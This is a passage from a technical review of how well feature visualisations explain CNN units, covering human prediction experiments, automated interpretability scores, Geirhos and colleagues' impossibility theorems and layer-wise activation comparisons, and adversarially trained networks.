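*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that later studies adapted. On one side of the screen, the participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly, and on the other side, nine that activate it as little as possible. The references are either synthetic images or dataset examples. Two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, appear in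 the middle, and the participant chooses the one they think activates the unit more.

A participant who guesses is right 50 per cent of the time. If participants guess whenever they don't know the answer, an accuracy of 82 per cent means they know it in 64 per cent of trials and guess correctly in half of the other 36 per cent. An accuracy of 60 per cent means they know it in only 20 per cent of trials.

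The task measures whether people can distinguish the photographs that excite a unit most from those that excite it least, which they can do without knowing why the unit responds. For example, a participant who mistook unit 379, the curve detector, for a clock detector would choose the photograph with a clock and be right. A synthesised image would correct this mistake but would not improve the participant's score.

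People can also succeed by elimination, choosing the photograph that looks less like the weakly activating references. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0 per cent of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. The real baseline is therefore somewhat above 50 per cent and differs between networks.

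### Photographs did better than synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues ran the task on channels of InceptionV1, using synthetic images made by the 2017 method and photographs intended as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. On correct trials, they were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

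In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 72 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs, so they made about three times as many mistakes with the synthetic images. Accuracy with synthetic images was ten points lower than in the first experiment, so its exact level is uncertain, but participants did better with photographs both times.

Elimination does not explain why photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did. In one condition of the second experiment, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. They scored 64 per cent with a synthetic image and 73 per cent with a photograph. Photographs also helped more in most layers of the network. Units that Olah and colleagues had picked out as especially interpretable were not significantly easier to predict than randomly chosen ones.

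One objection is that the comparison favours photographs because participants have to judge photographs. If a unit responds to birds, its strongest examples may all contain branches, and a participant can match the branches without noticing the birds. Using the most extreme photographs as both references and test images makes such matches more likely. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how a unit behaves on natural images. They add that supporters of synthetic images consider them more precise because the images need not look natural, and that this precision should have helped participants. The reply is fair if the aim is prediction, but it does not show that participants who saw photographs understood what caused the response. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly and could not tell how the participants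 had done it.

In the second experiment, participants who knew about feature visualisation, or at least about convolutional networks, did no better than the others (p = 0.44). With only 23 participants, a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed. The experts also judged each unit quickly, whereas the Circuits team spent months on a single family of curve detectors. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a specialist can learn from a synthetic image over a longer investigation.

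### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues' main argument for synthesis was that it shows what causes a unit to respond. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people learn this from the images. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered in a uniform colour. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Because both copies come from the same photograph, participants can no longer find the answer from a general resemblance to the reference images.

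The researchers assigned 50 online participants to each of five conditions. One group saw synthetic references and another saw photographs. A third saw five photographs and four synthetic images. A fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that most affected the unit's activation. The last group saw no references. Each participant answered 18 main trials, covering units from nine layers.

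| Task | No references | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Two photographs, second experiment | – | 72% | 91% |
| Two photographs, one reference image | – | 64% | 73% |
| One photograph with different parts covered | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

Participants given mixed or blurred references also scored 66 to 67 per cent. Synthetic images therefore helped, but no more than photographs did. Even the modest gain over having no references should be interpreted cautiously, because simple rules also beat chance. Always choosing the copy in which the square covered less of the main object gave 63 per cent, as did always choosing the copy in which it covered the less varied region, such as a patch of sky. Participants with synthetic images scored only about four points higher than someone could by following either rule without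 knowing anything about the unit. They also agreed with one another less than participants who saw photographs did.

Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. They had designed the task and knew the method well, so inexperience is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. The task itself may leave little room for improvement. A 90 by 90 pixel square covers about a sixth of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, so it is an imprecise way to remove one feature. Even the blurred photographs, which marked the important patch, did not help more. Accuracy tended to rise when the two copies differed more in activation.

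The experiment is good evidence that synthetic images have no large causal advantage, but it could have missed a small one. The later human test of MACO used a similar task for class outputs and found no significant benefit from showing Fourier pictures rather than no pictures.

Researchers normally look at both kinds of image, and comparing them separately could miss a benefit of combining them. The mixed condition only partly addresses this, because it replaced four of the nine photographs with synthetic images instead of adding synthetic images to all nine. It also used the occlusion task, where no reference type did better than the others. Borowski and colleagues left for future work a test of the combination in the task with two photographs, where the difference between the types is much larger.

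### Nine networks and harder photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images from the web. The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen units per network and collected 30 responses per unit in each condition. More than 1,900 people took part.

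With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80 per cent for every network. Accuracy was lower with synthetic images for all seven networks that the researchers tested with them. They made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers because the standard method produced incoherent pictures and they thought one step of the alternative method was hard to justify.

Synthetic images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples helped people predict a unit's behaviour significantly more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the link between noisy visualisations and adversarial patterns, since the optimiser should have fewer meaningless ways to raise a unit's activation in such a network. Photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic images, even for the adversarially trained network.

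None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the transformers did slightly worse. The researchers had chosen the number of units to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so the study can rule out a large benefit of scale more confidently than a small one. Small differences in the study's ranking also depend on the baseline. ResNet-50's raw score was 83 per cent and ViT-B/32's was 80. When Colin and colleagues subtracted the baselines from their elimination test, the order reversed. ResNet-50 was about 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 was about 27 above its own.

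The 2023 study also addresses the complaint that poor settings make synthetic images look worse than they need to. Most commonly used settings had been chosen for GoogLeNet, so Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of steps and the weight of the diversity term separately for each unit. They ran at least 2,500 steps and then looked for the largest diversity weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph.

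This is fairer than using the same values everywhere, but the rule may have made some diversity weights too large. Synthetic images can activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do, so the rule can allow a very large weight, and Olah and colleagues warned that the diversity term can add unrelated content. Cadena and colleagues' rule, which keeps the activation above 90 per cent of its maximum, is stricter. The experiment did not compare different diversity weights, so better-chosen ones might narrow the gap, though they would need to have a large effect to close it.

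The researchers then gave people a harder version of the task for units in ResNet-50 and in a version of it trained with CLIP's method. The reference images stayed the same, but the two photographs to choose between were less extreme. In the first test, the stronger photograph came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than 99 in 100 photographs do. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images. It fell further with photographs at the 95th percentile. The researchers did not test synthetic images at that level because accuracy with them was already so low.

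The gap between photographs and synthetic images did not narrow when the test used less extreme examples, which suggests that extreme examples were not the only reason photographs helped more. Both kinds of reference image show only what activates a unit most strongly, but most of its responses are weaker. The Circuits team had found the same with the curve detectors.

Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy when they used synthetic images. With photographs, confident answers were right more often than hesitant ones for almost all the networks, but with synthetic images this was true for two networks at most. A person may therefore feel that a synthetic image has made a unit clear without predicting its behaviour any better.

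### Scoring units without people

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) proposed a computed index of interpretability and checked it against human choices. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the two-photograph task itself.

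Their program replaces the participant with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating references, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two photographs to choose between. If $s(q, E)$ is the average similarity of photograph $q$ to the references in $E$, the program calculates

$$D = \big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)\big] - \big[s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)\big].$$

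If the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.25 to the weak ones, and the other photograph has similarities of 0.30 and 0.35, then $D$ is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. A sigmoid function converts $D$ into the probability of a correct choice, and the average of this probability over 20 trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

The only constant to fit is $\alpha = 0.16$, which sets how steeply the probability rises with $D$. The published formula is $\sigma(\alpha D)$, but DreamSim's similarities cannot exceed 1, so it cannot give a probability above about 0.65. The reported scores reach 0.99, which suggests that the program divides by $\alpha$ instead. In the example, dividing by $\alpha$ gives a probability of 0.87.

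The scores closely match human accuracy, with a correlation of 0.80 across individual units. The researchers estimated that random variation in the human data would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.82. They also picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks and tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

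DreamSim compares only how images look and has no information about the units, yet it predicts human accuracy almost as well as the data allow. This suggests that people may also solve much of the task by visual matching. If so, photographs may do better partly because they resemble other photographs, which is the objection to Borowski and colleagues' experiment. The result is not conclusive, because a person who understood a unit would find the same trials easy.

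Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.54). This supports the earlier finding that better networks are not easier to interpret, although the networks also differed in design and training. Wider layers tended to score higher, as expected if units in narrow layers have to combine unrelated features.

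A unit can score highly without doing anything interesting. A ResNet-50 scored above chance before any training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

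Other automatic measures also rely mainly on photographs. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes measures of how clear a unit's examples are and how many concepts they contain, and checks these measures against human judgement in user studies. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to assess whether the 20 photographs that most activate a neuron, shown with heatmaps, share a single feature. Such scores are useful for finding units worth examining further, but a good score from photographs is not evidence that a synthetic image of the same unit would help people predict its behaviour.

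### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between synthetic images and photographs on current networks. Görgün and colleagues used a multiple-choice test based on earlier work to compare ways of making synthetic images, and their method, VITAL, did best. Zhou and colleagues had people describe synthetic images and rate their clarity, but not predict activations. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that 16 non-experts found sparse-autoencoder features easier to interpret than raw neurons, but the participants saw photographs and image patches, not synthetic images.

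Colin and colleagues ran the largest of the recent studies and included newer networks, among them DINOv3 and SigLIP. They dropped the two-photograph task because people can solve it by elimination. Their participants saw one MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each photograph. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

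This set-up is closer to how researchers work because it provides both kinds of image together. But everyone saw the same combination, so the results cannot show whether the MACO image added anything to the photographs and heatmaps.

In the clicking task, a click on a spot with average activation scores 50 and a click on the most active spot scores 100. All units were directions found by sparse autoencoders.

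| Network | Clicking score | Confidence in descriptions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 3.68 |

The larger of the two networks trained on labelled images had the higher clicking score, so size alone does not make features harder to locate. All four general-purpose networks scored below the ViT-B of comparable size. Features were easier to interpret when their activity was concentrated in a small part of the image.

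Colin and colleagues found only negative correlations between a network's interpretability and its accuracy in classification or segmentation, from −0.48 to −0.77, though none was statistically significant. They conclude that a network's performance and interpretability are unrelated, but six networks are too few to establish this.

Participants were most confident with DINOv2 but had their lowest clicking scores on it. Their descriptions of its features also agreed less than those for any other network. So even with synthetic images, photographs and heatmaps together, people could feel sure of an interpretation that others did not share.

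## Whether the images explain how a network handles photographs

People may fail to predict a unit's behaviour from a synthesised image because the image is hard to interpret, or because the unit responds to photographs for reasons the image does not show. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined the second possibility in *Don't trust your eyes*. They compared a network's internal activity on synthesised images with its activity on photographs, and proved theorems about how much the input that most activates a unit can reveal about the unit's other responses. They concluded that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

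Supporters of the method had also aimed to understand how models work in real life. *Feature Visualization* calls unconstrained images interesting, but adds constraints for that purpose.

### A definition of unreliability

Let $m(u)$ be the image that a visualisation method $m$ produces for unit $u$. Geirhos and colleagues call the method unreliable if there are two units $u$ and $v$ for which

$$m(u) = m(v) \quad \text{although} \quad u \not\sim v,$$

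where $u \sim v$ means that the units behave in the same way. Someone who has only the image then cannot tell which behaviour to expect.

Their verbal definition differs from the formula. Under the verbal definition, a method is unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data, so similar units can look different. The formula describes the opposite fault, where units that behave differently share the same image, and the theorems concern this fault. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a person with access to a network can alter its visualisations almost arbitrarily with almost no change in its accuracy.

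The formal definition is hard for any method to meet, because one pair among all conceivable units is enough to make the method unreliable. A set of nine dataset examples also fails, since two units can share their nine strongest photographs and differ on the rest. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that their theorems extend to dataset examples. The practical question is whether such ambiguity arises in networks that people train.

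### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether feature visualisations explain how a network handles photographs, using an ordinary InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet. They visualised class outputs because it is clear what the "cat" output, for example, should respond to. They argue that if the visualisation of that output explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

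They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualisations of each with Lucent. They took the photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 per class, and left out any that the network misclassified. For each image they recorded the activations in 138 layers and sub-layers. They measured the similarity of two images at each layer by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations instead of their sizes. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

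At each layer they made three comparisons:

- photographs with other photographs of the same class, as an upper reference point, $\rho_{\text{same}}$;
- photographs with photographs of different classes, as a lower reference point, $\rho_{\text{diff}}$;
- visualisations with photographs of the class they were made for, $\rho_{\text{vis}}$.

They put the third result on a scale set by the other two:

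$$\text{score} = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Suppose cat photographs have a correlation of 0.30 with each other and 0.20 with photographs of other things. If cat visualisations have a correlation of 0.21 with cat photographs, the score is 0.1. A score of 0 means that a cat visualisation resembles a cat photograph no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

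The scores were close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a picture can show the right object with unusual edges and colours. Geirhos and colleagues put more weight on the middle layers, where units respond to patterns and parts of objects, because a visualisation of a cat should share some parts with a cat. Pearson correlation, which uses the activations themselves, and cosine similarity led to the same conclusion.

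The scores are approximate. The researchers estimated that a full comparison of the validation set would take about 1,800 years, so even for the ten classes they compared only a sample of the image pairs. The scale also magnifies small differences where the gap between the two reference points is small. The researchers dropped layers with a gap below 0.01, but with a gap of 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the correlation still moves the score by half the scale. They also smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers, so the overall trend is more trustworthy than the value at any one layer.

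A reviewer asked whether the visualisations scored badly only because they were unlike the training images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recalculated the reference points with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the same classes, on which standard networks lose roughly 10 to 15 per cent in accuracy. NINCO contains only classes absent from ImageNet. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled each other more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

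This rules out unfamiliar subjects as the explanation, but both collections consist of photographs. The researchers acknowledge that visualisations may be much further from the training images than NINCO is. Line drawings would be a more informative control, because if cat drawings that the network classifies correctly also scored near 0, the check would mainly be detecting that an image is not a photograph.

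### From different paths to no explanation

Whether this result justifies the conclusion "does not explain" depends on what the correlation measures. Geirhos and colleagues describe it as the overlap between two paths through the network, but they calculate it from activations alone. It therefore includes strongly active neurons that may have little effect on the class output. This is why Görgün and colleagues weight activations by relevance. In ResNet50, for example, they found a channel that was active on the background of a photograph but irrelevant to the ear detector they were visualising.

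A visualisation and a photograph can have a negative rank correlation even when they excite an output through the same features. Suppose a layer has four neurons. The first two respond to fur and whiskers, and the cat output is their sum. The other two respond to furniture and have no effect on the output. A typical cat photograph gives activations of 2, 1, 4 and 3, and the visualisation gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. The rank correlation is −0.6, although both images excite the cat output through fur and whiskers. The visualisation scores badly because it leaves out furniture, but Olah and colleagues would count that omission as a success.

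This defence works only for background that photographs of a class share. Content that varies between photographs lowers their correlation with each other, so an image without it should score higher. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a part shared by the class and an unrelated part of equal variance. Two photographs then correlate at 0.5, but the shared part alone correlates at 0.71 with each of them. An image containing only what all cat photographs share would therefore score above 1, but the visualisations scored far below 1.

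The score also depends on where features appear in an image, because the check compares activations position by position. InceptionV1's first convolution has 802,816 activations, one for each of 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions. If a channel's activations at four positions are 4, 3, 2 and 1 for one image and 1, 2, 3 and 4 for another, the correlation is −1, even though its average activation is the same for both. Photographs of a class tend to share a layout, with the subject near the middle, while a class visualisation often scatters several copies or fragments across the frame. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing images would show how much of the low score comes from this difference in layout.

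*Feature Accentuation* repeated the check with Pearson correlation. Ordinary visualisations, which start from noise, again scored poorly. Accentuated images, which start from a photograph, resembled photographs of the class more than those photographs resembled each other. The paper calls them "super-natural", but the calculation above gives a simpler reason for their high scores, which is that an image with exaggerated class features and little else should correlate well with every member of the class.

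The result also depends on a penalty for moving away from the original photograph's activations. Without it, the images drifted towards ordinary visualisations. A strong penalty made them score very well in the early layers but worse in the later ones, and an intermediate value worked best. Since the starting point and the penalty both favour photograph-like activations, a high score is partly a product of the method. It still shows that an optimised image can excite a class output while keeping a natural pattern of activity, which the first results had left in doubt.

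An image can produce a natural pattern of activity and still mislead viewers about what the network detects. *Feature Accentuation* starts from a photograph of an iguana and accentuates "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph inhibits most. The image changes substantially, and a viewer could wrongly infer that the network had found something like a school bus in the iguana. To prevent this, the method adds an attribution map that hides the regions where the photograph did not excite the unit. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar failure of their own check, in which a unit responds to grass but its visualisation shows realistic cows on grass. The image will pass the check, but a viewer may call the unit a cow detector.

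The check can therefore fail an image that shows a real cause and pass one that misleads. Even so, near-zero similarity in the middle layers is hard to reconcile with the idea that a class visualisation shows how the network combines parts to recognise a cat. It is weaker evidence that the features in the visualisation play no role when the network processes photographs. The check also covers only the class outputs of one network, so it gives no direct information about a unit such as a curve detector, which has only a few layers before it.

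### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

The theoretical argument concerns any method that shows a unit's strongest input, however natural the image looks. Take an "image" with a single pixel, whose brightness $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and two possible units:

$$f(x) = 1 - |x - 0.8|, \qquad g(x) = \max(0,\ 1 - 10\,|x - 0.8|).$$

The units $f$ and $g$ both peak at $x = 0.8$ with an activation of 1, so a perfect visualisation would be the same for both. But at $x = 0.5$, $f$ gives 0.7 and $g$ gives 0. The best input does not show that $f$ responds to a wide range of brightness and $g$ to a narrow one.

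Geirhos and colleagues give the viewer more than this. In their theorems, the viewer knows the exact inputs that produce the highest and lowest activations, as well as both activations:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\ x_{\max},\ f_{\min},\ f_{\max}).$$

This would distinguish $f$ from $g$, because the lowest value of $f$ is 0.2 and the lowest value of $g$ is 0. The viewer may then use any rule to predict the activation for a new input. The goal may be to predict $f(x)$ exactly, to predict it within some margin, or only to tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

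A viewer who predicts the halfway value $(f_{\min}+f_{\max})/2$ for every input is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no prediction rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general.

The proof constructs two functions that share all four known values. Suppose the minimum is 0 at $x = 0$ and the maximum is 1 at $x = 0.8$. The first function stays at 0 until $x = 0.4$, then rises steadily to 1 at 0.8. The second rises from 0 to 1 by $x = 0.4$ and stays there. At $x = 0.4$ the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both functions are made of straight pieces, so a neural network can represent them exactly.

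The table lists what the viewer can guarantee, depending on what they know about the unit beforehand.

| Known about the unit | Predict its activation, exactly or approximately | Tell whether the activation is nearer the maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It is made of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as inputs increase | No | No |
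| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

In most rows, "no" means that whatever rule the viewer uses, almost every function has a counterpart with the same visualisation on which the rule makes a large error. That error is at least half the range in most cases and at least a quarter for convex functions. Weighted sums are an exception, because the viewer can recover some of them completely.

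Even for a weighted sum of two pixels, the visualisation shows which way each pixel should change but not how much it matters. For example, one unit might compute $0.99x_1 - 0.01x_2 + 0.01$ and another $0.01x_1 - 0.99x_2 + 0.99$. For both, the best image has a white first pixel and a black second one, with an activation of 1, and the worst image is the reverse, with an activation of 0. But if both pixels are white, the first unit gives 0.99 and the second gives 0.01.

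These are worst-case results, which limits what they imply about real units. In the proofs, a prediction rule fails if it makes a large error on even one input, which can be random noise. In the one-pixel construction, the largest error occurs halfway between the best and worst inputs. For a real network, that midpoint would be a blend of two synthetic images, and a viewer who misjudged it might still predict the response to nearly every photograph correctly.

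The theorem also counts a network as trained if it minimises the average error on some set of data, and the proof chooses the data to suit the function it needs. The inputs in that data are spread evenly over all possible images, whereas real networks learn from photographs by gradient descent. These differences may make some of the counterexamples unlikely in real networks. Geirhos and colleagues respond that the functions in their counterexamples are very simple, so there is no obvious reason why training should avoid them, but they leave the question open.

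People predict how units respond from synthesised images more accurately than chance. This is consistent with the theorems, because the way a viewer interprets images may happen to suit a particular network's units. Geirhos and colleagues object that the viewer cannot know in advance whether it suits a given unit. Their proofs therefore show that a visualisation alone cannot guarantee knowledge of an unknown unit, but they do not estimate how often visualisations mislead.

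### Settings chosen by eye

Another criticism concerns how researchers arrive at the published images. *Feature Visualization*, an essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems with the same title as the 2017 article, points out that while the optimiser adjusts the image to raise the activation, researchers adjust the penalties, transformations and other settings until the images make sense to them. The formula does not include this second objective of making the images intelligible to people.

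If researchers keep only the settings that produce intelligible images, the images are poor evidence that the network has learned intelligible features. The essay compares this to a scientist trying several statistical analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result. Such exploration is useful if the scientist labels it as exploration, but it cannot confirm a hypothesis.

For one figure, Geirhos and colleagues themselves stopped optimising three images after 512 steps and the others after 6, 32 and 6, because those versions looked best. They add that there is no principled way to choose the number of steps. Bladon and Bent similarly replaced one face in their gallery with a clearer one.

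How serious the problem is depends on the claim. If a researcher tunes the settings once and applies them unchanged to every channel, the settings may make all the pictures smoother and more legible, but they cannot explain why one channel gives fur and another gives curves. That difference must come from the network or from random variation between runs. Tuning separately for each unit is riskier, because the researcher can stop when the picture matches an expectation. Neither procedure supports a general claim about how many units are interpretable unless the researcher fixes the settings and the standard of success before making the pictures.

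Tuning could also remove patterns that the network relies on, such as faint texture that people overlook. Researchers suppress fine patterns partly because they assume these do not matter in photographs, but the essay notes that nobody has conclusively shown this. Muzellec and colleagues' experiment with filtered gradients is somewhat reassuring, but it tested how useful the gradient is in general, so a few units could still depend on fine texture.

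### Images as hypotheses and as artificial stimuli

One reply to all these criticisms is that a visualisation is only meant to suggest a hypothesis. *Feature Visualization* treats the images of the dog-fur unit this way, and the researchers checked their interpretation against photographs. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise researchers to use visualisations for exploration but not for confirming hypotheses, and always alongside other methods, including dataset examples.

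The curve detectors are the best evidence that this can work, because tests with drawings, photographs and weights supported the first interpretation of their pictures. But they are only one well-studied family, so they do not show how often interpretations pass such tests. To measure that, researchers would have to write down an interpretation for each unit in a random sample and test them all, including those for units with unpromising pictures.

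Olah and colleagues also made the stronger claim that synthesising images isolates the causes of a network's responses. An unnatural image can do this. Hubel and Wiesel's bar of light looked nothing like the scenes a cat normally sees, but it still revealed what the cell responded to. A more natural stimulus would have made it harder to tell which part of the scene mattered.

But Hubel and Wiesel could also move and rotate the bar and observe how the response changed, while a visualisation is a single extreme stimulus. It may also show a cause that never operates in photographs. For example, a unit might take the larger of two inputs. One input responds to fur and reaches 10 in photographs. The other responds to a fine grid and could reach 50, but stays at 0 because no photograph contains the grid. The visualisation would show the grid, which can excite the unit but doesn't help explain its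 response to a dog. The processing-path check would warn of this problem, because the grid would leave the earlier fur units inactive.

The direct way to find out what makes a network respond to a photograph is to change the photograph. Bykov and colleagues added Chinese characters to ordinary images and measured the effect on a suspected character detector. *Feature Accentuation* uses optimisation to find informative changes to a particular photograph. In one example, InceptionV1 mistakes a barber's shop for a truck, and accentuating "truck" turns a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. In another, it mistakes a picture of archery for a chainsaw, apparently because the arrows' orange tips resemble a handle and their grey shafts resemble a blade. Covering the curtain or recolouring the arrows would test these plausible explanations.

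The paper also reports a small test with people, using photographs that strongly excited a unit but differed from its usual top examples. Participants predicted which of two similar photographs would excite the unit more. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time with accentuated images, 55.9 per cent with dataset examples and 50.3 per cent with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but each average has a standard error of about 5 points, so the lead over dataset examples is uncertain.

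### Adding structure to restore guarantees

The impossibility theorems also indicate what would make a visualisation more informative. Suppose the viewer knows that a unit's activation cannot change faster than the input does. If the activation peaks at 1 when the input is 0.8, it must be at least 0.7 when the input is 0.5. This rules out $g$, which changes ten times as fast as the input. If the limit on the rate of change were 10, the activation at 0.5 could be anything from 0 to 1. Mathematicians call this limit a Lipschitz constant, and it helps only when it is small enough for the distances between the inputs of interest.

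A different constraint on the image can help too. The two weighted sums above share a visualisation because each pixel can go fully black or white, however small its weight. If the overall strength of the image is fixed instead, as in Erhan and colleagues' original method, the best image is proportional to the weights. One unit's image would then change almost only the first pixel, and the other's almost only the second. Geirhos and colleagues note that such regularisation could make weighted sums predictable. This guarantee does not extend to deep units, because they are not weighted sums.

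Geirhos and colleagues looked for a related effect in real units. They reasoned that a unit that behaves more like a weighted sum should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started from strongly activating photographs and measured the angle by which the gradient turned between optimisation steps. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps had scored higher in an earlier test on people, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score (p = 0.001). The relationship weakened when they included later steps. A second measure, the distance of the whole optimisation path from a straight line, showed no relationship with the scores (correlation 0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and the second result supports their caution.

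A more radical option is to show something other than the maximum. Zhou and colleagues do this with EnergyDPS, which samples from $q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$, where $p$ describes natural images. Rearranging the formula gives

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

Someone who knew both distributions completely could therefore recover the unit's activation on every natural image, up to a constant. The maximum alone is not enough to do this. In the one-pixel example, with $\beta = 5$ and all brightness values equally common, a brightness of 0.5 is 22 per cent as likely as 0.8 for the unit $f$, but only 0.7 per cent as likely for $g$. One could tell from the samples that $f$ is broadly tuned and $g$ is narrowly tuned. In practice a person sees only a handful of samples, and they come from a diffusion model that may misrepresent the distribution of natural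 images.

Zhou and colleagues also criticise the alternative of collecting all photographs above a threshold activation. If strong activations are rare, most of the selected photographs will lie just above the threshold, and a small change to it can replace many of them. In a two-dimensional simulation with an average activation of 6, a slight increase in the target changed the thresholded distribution about twice as much as the distribution from their own method. The total variation distances, which measure the largest difference in the probability of any set of outcomes, were 0.032 and 0.015. They designed the simulation to illustrate the theory, so it does not show how large the effect is for real photographs.

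### Adversarially trained networks

Researchers can also change the network instead of the visualisation method. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the average error $\mathcal{L}$ on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the error after the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

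$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. Because people hardly notice such changes, the network has to rely less on patterns that people cannot see.

Engstrom and colleagues first took two unrelated photographs and altered one until its activations in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary network nearly matched those of the other. The altered image still looked like the photograph it started from. This is a problem for ordinary networks and also for the processing-path check, because an image can closely match a photograph in a late layer and still show something completely different.

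When the experiment was repeated on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the altered image came to resemble the second photograph. It could not match that photograph's activations while staying close to the first photograph, even when the allowed changes were far larger than those used in training. The same was true for photographs of classes the network had never been trained on. In such a network, similar late activations are better evidence of similar visible content.

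Engstrom and colleagues then visualised individual units in that layer by gradient ascent, without penalties or other regularisation. An ordinary ResNet-50 often produced images that resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out, but the adversarially trained network produced recognisable features. A given unit showed the same feature whether the search began from noise or from different photographs, and the feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly. The researchers judged this by eye, but the result weakens the objection about tuning, because the method had far fewer settings to adjust to make the images legible.

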